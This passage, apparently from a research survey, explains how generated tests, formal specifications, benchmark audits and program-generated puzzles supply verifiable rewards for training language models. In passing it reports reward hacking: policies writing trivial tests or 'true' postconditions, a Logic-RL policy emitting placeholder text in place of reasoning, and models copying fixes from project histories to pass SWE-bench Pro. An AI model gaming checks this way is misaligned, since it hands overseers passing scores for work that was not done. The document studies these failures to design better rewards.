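Multiple choice makes a task checkable by taking the writing away from the policy. Test generation lets the policy write a complete output and checks what that output does. The developer starts from a *specification*, a description of what the output must do, and turns it into tests. This works best for programming, because a computer can run the output:

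1. A model reads the specification and writes tests. Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should return.
2. The policy reads the same specification and writes a program.
3. A computer runs the program on every test input and compares the results with the expected outputs.
4. The policy earns 1 if every result matches and 0 otherwise. Some systems pay for each passed test instead.

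The method only helps if tests are easier to get right than programs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that they usually are, because a model can write a test without finding a general algorithm. For example, a child can see that the middle value of 1, 2 and 3 is 2 without knowing how to program. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, are less optimistic, because working out the expected output for a complicated input can take as much reasoning as writing the program.

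### Sound and discriminative tests

A test suite is *sound* if it accepts correct programs and *discriminative* if it rejects wrong ones. An unsound suite causes false rejections, and a suite that discriminates poorly causes false acceptances.

Suppose the specification is "Write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers." The median is the middle value of the sorted list if its length is odd, and the average of the two middle values if its length is even. A faulty program sorts the list correctly but returns the higher of the two middle values when the length is even.

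| Test input | Correct output | Faulty program's output | Does the test catch the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | No |
| [7, 1, 5, 3, 9] | 5 | 5 | No |
| [1, 2, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | No |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 2.5 | 3 | Yes |

Odd-length lists would never expose the bug, and an even-length list misses it if the two middle values are equal. A suite made of the first three tests is sound, but it gives the faulty program the same reward as a correct one.

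The specification also doesn't say what the function should return for an empty list. Python's standard library raises an error, while the numerical library NumPy returns a "not a number" value. Both are reasonable, so a test that requires either one rejects good programs. This is a specification error, and a more careful test writer can't fix it without asking what the user wants.

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* about models that revise their programs after seeing test results. Running code can reveal how a library behaves, but not what the user wanted but left out of the description, so some loss remains however much feedback the model receives. The proof doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but the same limit should apply there, because the generated tests come from the same incomplete description.

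### Why adding tests can make a suite worse

A test with the wrong expected output rejects every correct program. If each of ten tests has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a correct program passes all ten with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

More tests catch more bugs but also bring in more errors. The table assumes that each test has a 30% chance of catching a given wrong program.

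| Number of tests | Chance that a correct program passes all of them | Chance that the wrong program fails at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% |
| 5 | 77% | 83% |
| 10 | 60% | 97% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.9% |

With ten tests, the 40% false rejection rate means that no correct program can earn the reward on 40% of the problems, because every attempt at a problem normally runs against the same suite. If all the attempts at such a problem fail, GRPO learns nothing from it. If a wrong program happens to make the same mistake as the test, it earns the reward and GRPO reinforces it.

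Untrained models get far more than 5% of tests wrong. Wang and colleagues found that only 35.7% of the tests that Qwen2.5-14B wrote for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, were correct. At that rate, only about one in 30,000 ten-test suites would contain no errors.

Counting the passed tests tolerates errors much better. Let $p$ be the share of tests that are correct, $a$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $b$ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. A correct program passes a share $p$ of the tests, and a wrong program passes $pa + (1-p)b$. The difference is

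$$\mu = p(1-a) - (1-p)\,b$$

Wang and colleagues prove that if $\mu$ is positive, the chance that a correct program passes more tests than a wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. In one of their experiments, $a$ was 36.5% and $b$ was 9.1%. At those rates, if only half the tests were correct, correct programs would pass 50% of all the tests and wrong programs about 23%.

The proof assumes that the tests are independent, but a model that misunderstands a specification may repeat the misunderstanding in most of its tests. If the same model also writes the programs, some may contain the same mistake and would then pass more tests than the correct programs.

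### Rewarding a model for good tests

Wang and colleagues developed CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 of each, and CURE runs every program on every test. It also runs the programs on *labelled* tests, which come with the dataset and are assumed to be correct. A program earns a reward for each labelled test it passes and counts as correct if it passes them all.

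The reward for a generated test depends on which programs it accepts:

- If every correct program passes, the test earns 1 for each wrong program that fails.
- If any correct program fails, the test loses 1 for each wrong program that passes.

Suppose the model writes several correct median programs and two wrong ones. Program A returns the higher of the two middle values, and program B returns the mean.

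| Generated test | Correct programs | Program A | Program B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] → 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] → 2.5 | Pass | Fails | Pass | 1 |
| [1, 2, 3, 10] → 2.5 | Pass | Fails | Fails | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] → 3 | Fail | Passes | Fails | −1 |

A simpler reward would be 1 whenever all the correct programs pass. It would be the same for the first test as for the third, so the model could get a reward of 1 by writing trivial tests. When Wang and colleagues tried this reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward.

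The training set contained 4,500 problems from programming competitions. The table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's results on five sets of programming problems. Program accuracy is the share of problems the model solves in one attempt.

| Benchmark | Correct tests before | Correct tests after | Program accuracy before | Program accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8% | 73.3% | 36.4% | 47.5% |
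| MBPP | 72.8% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7% | 81.4% | 33.5% | 40.5% |
| CodeContests | 43.8% | 86.0% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| CodeForces | 20.7% | 82.3% | 7.3% | 12.1% |

The tests improved much more than the programs did. But even at 81.4% accuracy, only about one in eight ten-test suites would be free of errors, so rewarding a program only for passing every test would still be risky.

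In the most important experiment for this conversion, a CURE model with 4 billion parameters wrote tests that served as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B to program for 150 steps. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-14B improved about as much as it did with labelled tests. This suggests that a small model's tests can replace labelled ones when training another model to program.

However, the small model had learned to write tests with the help of labelled ones. The experiment therefore shows that a tester trained on labels can then replace them, but not that developers can avoid labels entirely. Wang and colleagues leave training without any labelled data to future work. The problems were also competition exercises, whose descriptions are usually much more precise than ordinary users' requests.

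### Tests that find bugs are harder to get right

An unusual input is more likely to break a program, but its correct output is harder to work out. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off with ATGen. Their model receives a problem and a faulty program, and writes a test input and its expected output. It earns separate rewards for a correct output, for a correct test that exposes the bug, and for using the prescribed format.

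Several versions of the reward were tested on a model with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Rewarding any input that could expose the bug, even with a wrong expected output, produced useful inputs 62.6% of the time, but only 44.7% of the tests had correct expected outputs. Rewarding only tests that were both correct and revealing raised correctness to 67.7% but lowered the share of useful inputs to 47.5%. About 30% of the tests met both conditions under either reward, so the change only replaced one kind of mistake with the other.

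ATGen makes the bugs harder to find during training. When the model's test exposes a faulty program, GPT-4o-mini writes more solutions to the same problem. ATGen looks for one that passes the new test but fails the human-written tests, and uses it as the next program to attack. ATGen samples ordinary attempts instead of asking for deliberate bugs, so that the model learns to find realistic mistakes.

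The table shows results on 911 faulty programs. UTGen is an earlier test writer that learned by imitation.

| Test writer | Tests with a correct output | Correct tests that also expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGen, 7B | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% |
| ATGen without harder bugs, 7B | 71.6% | 34.0% |
| ATGen, 7B | 74.4% | 37.0% |

Both columns show percentages of all the tests. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and the harder bugs added 3 points. About half of ATGen's correct tests still missed the bug. On the hardest third of the programs, only 21% of its tests were correct and exposed the bug.

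Li and colleagues also used generated tests to train a 3-billion-parameter model to program. The model learned more from ATGen's tests than from those of UTGen or the untrained Qwen model. This suggests that better tests make a better reward, but the comparison included only generated tests, so it doesn't show how close ATGen's tests came to human-written ones.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write correct tests first, then tests that also expose wrong programs. In the first stage, a test earns a reward of 1 if its expected output matches that of a known correct solution and the model didn't copy the test from the examples in the problem. Once about 75% of the tests succeed, a test must also expose a wrong program that the model itself recently wrote.

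Starting with the stricter reward worked badly because the model almost never earned it. The easier stage gives the model a skill it can then refine.

The next table gives the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved. In the "chosen by tests" columns, the model wrote 16 programs for each TACO problem or 32 for each LiveCodeBench problem, plus one test per program. A script then used the test results to pick the final answer. The imitation model learned from the programs and tests of a larger model.

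| Training | TACO, one attempt | TACO, chosen by tests | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, chosen by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 18.7 | 28.6 | 43.0 |
| Imitation | 18.9 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
| Two-stage reinforcement learning | 24.1 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 48.8 |

Training used the dataset's own tests, not the generated ones, to reward programs. These results therefore show that the generated tests became better at picking out correct programs, but not that they would work as a training reward. For the untrained model on LiveCodeBench, choosing programs with the human-written public tests solved 46.0% of the problems, 3 percentage points more than choosing with generated tests.

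In a separate experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on both programs and tests produced better programs than training on programs alone. This fits Jiao and colleagues' finding that learning to rank programs improves a model's own programming.

All three methods need a source of truth during training. CURE uses labelled tests, ATGen uses a known solution and human-written tests, and the two-stage method uses a known solution and the dataset's tests. They can therefore train only on problems that somebody has already solved, although the trained tester can then write tests for new problems.

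### Proving that a program meets its specification

Tests check a program on only a few inputs. A *formal specification* states the requirements in a precise language, so a verifier can try to prove that a program meets them for every permitted input. The programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier, and its specifications can include *preconditions*, which restrict the inputs, and *postconditions*, which the output must satisfy.

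A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. Any program that finishes satisfies the postcondition "true", so a model rewarded for verified programs could write "true" as the postcondition every time. Other weak postconditions are less obvious. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, "the result is at least as large as every number in the list" is too weak, because returning 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] satisfies it.

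*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to avoid such weak specifications. It reverses the usual task by giving the model a finished program and having it write the specification. To check the specification, the system runs the program on an input, records the output and then changes it to a wrong value. For example, if the program returns 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], an accurate specification should reject 100 as the output for that list. Huang and colleagues call these impossible input-output pairs *spectests*.

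The reward rises in steps. A candidate earns 0.05 if the system can extract its code, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if the verifier proves that the program meets the specification. The last part is

$$0.50 \times \frac{\text{spectests that the specification rejects}}{\text{all spectests}}$$

A verified specification that rejects one spectest in four receives a reward of 0.625, and one that rejects three in four receives 0.875. Candidates receive no reward if they change the program, make the verifier assume something without proof, or contain trivial conditions such as "true".

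For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the spectests from the reward lowered the average share of impossible pairs that its specifications rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for verification instead raised that share to 29.4%, but the model then wrote fewer provable specifications than before reinforcement learning. A specification that rejects everything would score perfectly on the spectests, so soundness has to come first.

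In one example, a function had to report whether a list contained an item with a given name. The dataset's reference specification rejected only two of eight spectests. Another method gave full marks to any specification at least as strong as the reference, and it stopped at one that rejected five. Huang and colleagues' graded reward kept giving higher scores to stronger specifications until the model found one that rejected all eight.

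Results were modest on 232 longer programs that the models had not trained on. With eight attempts per program, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a provable specification for 16.8% of them, up from 11.2% before reinforcement learning. The share of rejected spectests rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. GPT-5.1 did better on proofs (22.8%) and slightly worse on spectests (26.3%).

SpecRL can't check whether a program does what its user wanted, because it derives the specification from the program. If the faulty median function were the input, an accurate specification would describe its faulty behavior. Someone still has to translate the user's request into formal terms, and no proof can confirm that the translation is right.

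### Errors in human-written tests

Experienced programmers also write tests that reject good solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request along with the project's code, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests pass. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

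OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- **Tests that demand a particular implementation (35.5%).** One task asked for a tool to read type hints, which are labels that tell a reader what kind of data a variable holds. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
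- **Tests that check unrequested features (18.8%).** The original change to a mathematics library had fixed three problems. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- **Other faults (5.1%).**

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. If all the other problems were sound, the overall share would be about 16%.

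Such tests can also reward memory. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. If used as a training reward, these tests would reinforce recalling the original change over solving the stated problem.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first flagged 286. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%).

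An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%. Some tests required the exact class names the maintainers had used. The estimates differ partly because OpenAI also counted tests that were too lenient.

The audits seem to contradict Gupta and Joshi's finding that test suites for code usually err by accepting wrong programs, perhaps partly because the first audit examined only problems that a model often failed. Such problems are more likely to reveal tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so people may notice missing tests that an automatic review overlooks.

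When tests are used as training rewards, lenient ones would usually do more harm than strict ones because, like other false acceptances, they reward wrong solutions. Models can also pass tests by copying the answer if they have access to it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

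### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

Even a sound and discriminative suite covers only what the program does when it runs. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* that a program can behave correctly and still be insecure, slow or hard to read. Maintainers care about all of these because they have to keep working with the code.

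In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge into the project. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

In a larger comparison that METR published in March 2026, maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Maintainers sometimes reject good human work too, and METR adjusted for this. The models had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a human contributor would, so the result doesn't rule out that they could have fixed the problems.

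This gap is a specification error, and more tests of the program's behaviour would not close it. Masud and colleagues describe a remedy that adds a learned reward for qualities such as readability, but only when the program passes its tests, so the policy can't make up for wrong code with a pleasant style. The policy can still hack the added reward.

### Tests for ordinary instructions

Some requirements of a written answer are also easy to test. If a user asks for a product description of at most 100 words, without commas and in three paragraphs, a short program can check all three conditions. QUEST's evaluation scripts apply the same idea to research answers, and use a language model to judge what code can't check.

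IFEval, a test that Google researchers published in 2023, consists of about 500 prompts with requirements of this kind. The requirements fall into 25 types, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or a particular output format. The checks are rarely wrong about whether a response meets these requirements, but they don't test the rest of the request, so a description of the wrong product could meet all three conditions in the example above.

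The narrow range of requirements also makes gains from training hard to interpret. *Tulu 3* took its constraint types from IFEval, so a model trained on its data practises the same kinds of requirement that IFEval measures. A higher score may mean that the model has learned to follow instructions more carefully, or only that it has learned to count words and avoid commas.

IFBench, which the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators published in 2025, tests models on 58 types of requirement that don't appear in IFEval. Many models that did very well on IFEval did much worse on these, and even leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to the small set of constraints in IFEval.

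Training on a wider variety of constraints raised scores on the unseen ones, so the skill transfers to some extent. But the trained models tended to put the constraint ahead of the request, for example by meeting a word limit with a less useful answer. Combining the checks with a reward model's score reduced this problem. Zhang and colleagues similarly had to add a reward model to keep their multiple-choice policy writing full responses.

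## Puzzles and logic problems generated by program

A single program can generate both a puzzle and its answer, so nobody has to supply a solution or labelled tests. The program can produce as many new puzzles as training needs and make them harder by changing a single setting, such as the size of a grid.

Unlike most of the earlier proxy tasks, a Sudoku isn't a version of any task that people need a language model for, since a short program can solve it more reliably. Developers train on puzzles because they hope the practice improves reasoning in general, and the case for puzzles depends entirely on that transfer. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) compares puzzle training to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand even though a calculator is faster.

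### How a program writes and checks a puzzle

In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights", a program can try all four combinations of knight and knave and check whether each statement is true exactly when its speaker is a knight.

| A | B | "B is a knave" (A) | "We are both knights" (B) | Consistent? |
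|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | No, a knight lies |
| Knight | Knave | True | False | Yes |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | No, a knight lies |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | No, a knave tells the truth |

So A is a knight and B is a knave. In general, let $k_i$ be 1 if person $i$ is a knight and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i(k)$ be 1 if that person's statement is true under the combination $k$. A combination fits if

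$$k_i = S_i(k) \quad \text{for every person } i$$

With $n$ people there are $2^n$ combinations, or 256 for eight people and about a million for 20. The program keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination fits. If B had said "A is a knave", two would fit, because either person could be the knight. If anyone says "I am a knave", none fits.

A puzzle's few sentences contain everything relevant to solving it, a guarantee that inverted research questions lack. Blind guessing also works less often on larger puzzles, succeeding a quarter of the time with two people but less than 1% of the time with seven.

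A program can sometimes check answers to a puzzle without solving it, even when solving it would take very long. Zeng and colleagues' Sudoku generator fills in a complete grid and then hides some of the numbers. The verifier checks the rows, columns and blocks, so it accepts any valid solution. For calculus problems, a program can invent a function, differentiate it, and ask the policy to recover the original.

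### What differs between the collections

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains only on knights and knaves puzzles. Later collections contain many kinds of puzzle, each with its own generator and verifier. They include SynLogic (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), Enigmata (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) and RLVE-Gym (Zeng and colleagues).

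| Collection | Kinds of problem | How it sets the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL | 1 | Number of people (three to seven in training) and complexity of their statements |
| SynLogic | 35 | A fixed range, from what ordinary chat models sometimes solve to the limit of strong reasoning models |
| Enigmata | 36 | Adjustable settings, which developers use to mix easy, medium and hard puzzles |
| Reasoning Gym | Over 100 | Adjustable settings, which can rise during training |
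| RLVE-Gym | 400 | A separate level for each kind of problem, which rises automatically |

The collections also differ in how much they resemble school subjects. Reasoning Gym includes algebra, arithmetic and geometry, and RLVE-Gym includes calculus and problems from programming competitions, which the policy has to work out without running code. Gains on mathematics tests after training on these two therefore come partly from familiar material. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to pictures and describes 520 environments that test visual reasoning.

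The difficulty also has to suit the policy. Liu and colleagues had to drop eight kinds of puzzle for their 7-billion-parameter model, which never solved them even in easier versions. RLVE starts every kind of problem at level 0 and adds a level whenever the policy gets at least 90% right at the current maximum. It also drops the lowest levels once the range becomes too wide.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed difficulty ranges on two tasks, sorting lists and multiplying numbers. With a narrow, easy range, the policy mastered every problem and stopped learning. With a very wide range, most problems were too hard for it to learn from. When they trained on 256 kinds of problem together, the difficulty levels reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12, so no single fixed range would suit them all.

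Each verifier still has to be written, and some contain mistakes. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Enigmata's verifiers for two kinds of puzzle accepted only one stored solution, although others were valid. Enigmata's crosswords also contained made-up filler letters, which the corrected version leaves out. *AutoLogi* (2025), in which language models write the verifiers, found errors in about 3% of the results. Zeng and colleagues also tried having language models build environments, but couldn't get reliable quality without human work, so they wrote all 400 by hand.

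### Problems that the policy writes for itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have the policy invent its own training problems. Each one involves a program, an input and the output that the program returns. Suppose the program returns the second-smallest number in a list, the input is [4, 1, 3] and the output is 3. The policy practises three kinds of problem:

- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input, it predicts the output, 3.
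- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output, it finds an input that works. [3, 0, 9] is as good as the original.
- **Induction.** Given inputs and outputs, it writes the program.

Running the code settles whether an answer is right, so nobody has to label anything. The policy also earns a reward for proposing good problems. If it solves a proposed problem in a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward for the proposal is

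$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem solved in two of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight gets 0.125. The reward thus favours hard problems that the policy can sometimes solve. It doesn't measure whether the policy learns anything useful from a problem, and a long multiplication could be hard only because it is tedious. The policy is, however, instructed to propose problems unlike its earlier ones.

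Another way to avoid writing problems is to have the policy play against itself. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses two-player zero-sum games. The rules determine the winner, and the opponent improves along with the policy, so nobody has to set the difficulty. But because the two players' rewards always add up to zero, a policy that plays both sides averages zero however well it plays, and developers have to measure progress with other tests.

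### Gains on outside tests

The table collects the main transfer claims. All scores are percentages.

| Study | Model before training | Training problems | Outside test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, 600 steps | MATH | 48.5 → 58.2 |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | The same kinds, 800 steps | MATH | 45.1 → 46.2 |
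| Xie and colleagues (Logic-RL) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Fewer than 5,000 puzzles | AIME 2021–2024 | 125% above the starting score |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | About 16,000 puzzles | AIME 2024 | 0.3 → 10.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Base | About 33,000 puzzles | AIME 2024 | 4.5 → 19.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues (Absolute Zero) | Qwen, 7B base | Written by the policy | Average of mathematics tests | +10.9 points |
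| Zeng and colleagues | ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Unlimited, from 400 environments | Average of six tests of mathematics, coding and logic | +3.37 points |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. Xie and colleagues report theirs as a relative increase. A 125% increase from a score of 6%, for example, would be only 7.5 percentage points. The model improved much more on the puzzles, from 19% to 89% on average, and it solved 67% of eight-person puzzles after training on puzzles with at most seven people.

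Stojanovski and colleagues' results depend heavily on the starting model. Training on the same kinds of problem added 9.7 points to Qwen's MATH score and 1.1 to Llama's. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, both models gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error.

Several of the studies also start from *base* models, which have learned only to continue text and often fail because they lack practice answering questions. Liu and colleagues also report scores for the instruction-trained versions of the same models, which makes it possible to check for this effect.

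| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 0.3 | 64.6 | 30.0 |
| 7B, ordinary instruction training | 6.3 | 76.4 | 52.5 |
| 7B, puzzles only | 10.0 | 71.8 | 55.0 |
| 32B, base | 4.5 | 68.6 | 45.0 |
| 32B, ordinary instruction training | 10.0 | 82.2 | 57.5 |
| 32B, puzzles only | 19.6 | 82.0 | 57.5 |

The puzzle-trained models clearly beat the instruction-trained ones only on AIME, by 3.7 and 9.6 points, and AIME 2024 has just 30 problems. Even on BBEH, a hard test of logical reasoning, the smaller puzzle-trained model scored 8.0 against 12.4 for the instruction-trained one, though the 32B puzzle-trained model won by 25.5 to 17.5. Absolute Zero's gains may shrink in the same way, since it also applies reinforcement learning directly to base models. Its results are still notable because training similar models on human-written coding problems raised their mathematics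 scores by only 0.65 points. SpyRL, a method based on games with a hidden answer, uses Absolute Zero as a baseline.

Enigmata's results don't establish whether training on puzzles helps. Chen and colleagues report that its puzzles improved a large model's scores on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. But their own 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems as well as puzzles in both stages, according to ByteDance Seed's project page, *Enigmata*, so that model's mathematics scores don't isolate the effect of the puzzles.

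### Puzzles compared with mathematics problems

Liu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 17,000 puzzles, for the same number of steps. Their mathematics scores were about equal, and the second model scored nearly 10 points higher on a logic benchmark. The second model had less practice on mathematics, so it may have learned as much mathematics from the puzzles as it would have from the practice they replaced, or that practice may have added little.

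They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding, with and without 17,000 puzzles, again for the same number of steps.

| Test | Mathematics and coding | Mathematics, coding and puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (logic) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.5 | 35.8 |

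Adding the puzzles raised logic scores by 6 to 10 points and other scores by 1 to 2. The same base model trained on puzzles alone reached 19.6 on AIME, far below the 34.5 here, although the two runs weren't designed for comparison.

Zeng and colleagues report a better result for generated problems. Starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not yet received reinforcement learning for reasoning, they trained one copy on RLVE-Gym's generated problems and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The copy trained on RLVE-Gym scored about 2 points higher on average. It scored higher on logic, coding and most of the mathematics tests, and about the same on AIME. The generated problems were also much cheaper, since DeepMath-103K cost roughly $138,000 to build.

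The +3.37 in the table of transfer claims comes from their other experiment, which uses a weaker comparison. The starting model had stopped improving on its original 136,000 problems, and continuing to train on them with more than three times as much computation added 0.49 points, so almost any new material might have done better.

### How practice on puzzles could help with mathematics

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of whether puzzles help with mathematics, because neither stage of its training contained any mathematics. The test used four kinds of grid puzzle and OLMo3, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned mathematics from earlier training.

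The model could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, so reinforcement learning had almost no correct answers to reward. It was therefore trained to imitate correct solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Maniparambil and colleagues tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right.

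| Stage of training | Problems solved in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Before any puzzles | 16% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual reasoning | 36% |

The reward alone therefore accounts for 6 of the 20 points, or six problems, and part of that could be chance. The first 7 points came from imitating a stronger model, whose style of reasoning may have mattered more than the puzzles. The bonus also gave only a modest advantage when the model had one attempt, which is how people normally use it.

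They then used a classifier to label each stretch of reasoning by its purpose, such as calculating, checking or proposing a guess to test. Before training on the puzzles, the model hardly ever checked its work on the mathematics problems. After imitation it checked four times per output on average, and it also began to propose guesses and backtrack from them. Ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the length of its unbroken runs of calculating and checking, but cut guesses by 70% and backtracking by 80%, probably because trying alternatives earns no extra reward once the policy knows which method works on a kind of puzzle.

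The bonus countered this by giving extra reward to correct outputs with reasoning to which a frozen copy of the model assigned low probability. It brought back much of the guessing and backtracking. On 123 problems from another competition, the model trained with the bonus solved 49.6%, compared with 46.3% after imitation alone, a difference of four problems.

These experiments support a limited form of transfer. Puzzles contain no facts about mathematics, so the gains must come from better use of what the model already knew.

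### More puzzles or more kinds of puzzle

A single generator can produce unlimited problems, but they all follow the same rules, so generating more of them doesn't add variety. Zeng and colleagues trained versions of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 kinds of problem and tested them on 50 kinds that none of them had seen. All four models scored higher with each increase in the number of kinds.

*Witness* (2026) reached the same conclusion with interactive puzzle games. After ten steps of training on fixed levels, the model completed an average of 6.44 levels of one game, up from 1.19. It improved on two other games and did slightly worse on a fourth. The gains carried over to new levels of the same games, so the developers decided to add games with different rules rather than more levels.

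Both results concern puzzles. Zeng and colleagues took their 50 unseen kinds from the same hand-written collection as the training problems. They ran tests outside puzzles only for models trained on all 400 kinds, so they didn't measure whether going from 16 kinds to 400 improves performance on mathematics or coding. Maniparambil and colleagues saw gains with just four kinds of puzzle, which suggests that great variety isn't always necessary.

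Reinforcement learning may not be necessary either. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses broad collections of generated problems for ordinary training on correct completions. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on mathematics text, ordinary training worked better than rewards for prediction, but none of the studies in the table of transfer claims compares it with reinforcement learning on the same puzzles with the same amount of computation.

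### Where the gains stop

Transfer is weaker outside mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on separate kinds of task and found that puzzles improved mathematics but not coding. Within mathematics, *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) found that training on nonograms, in which number clues show which squares of a grid to fill, helped most with geometry, while every kind of puzzle slightly lowered scores in applied and computational mathematics.

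Gains on one kind of puzzle also sometimes fail to carry over to other kinds. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one category at a time. Training on algorithms raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%. But training on algebra or games lowered its score on visual pattern puzzles from 6.5% to about 4.2%, and training on logic slightly lowered its score on games.

The outside tests in these studies cover mathematics, coding, science and logic. Zeng and colleagues leave creative writing and research reports to future work, because such tasks have no clear structure that a program could use to control difficulty. In the most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues found that practice on a mathematical proxy task made a model's creative writing worse.

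In *Logic-RL*, Chinese words began to appear in the model's reasoning as a side effect of training, although all the puzzles were in English. The reward covered only the final answer and the layout, so it did not directly discourage mixing languages, though outputs that did so tended to earn lower rewards. The layout rules also led to reward hacking at first, when the policy wrote placeholder phrases such as "thinking process here" instead of reasoning.

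Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may also make models worse at following instructions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models trained to reason at length became worse at keeping to a requested format or constraint. Most of that evidence comes from mathematics and coding, so it's unclear how far it applies to puzzles.

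### What a puzzle leaves out

Suppose a manager wants to know why a team missed a deadline. One colleague says she sent the file on Friday, and another says he never received it. This resembles a knights-and-knaves puzzle, but it is a different and harder kind of problem.

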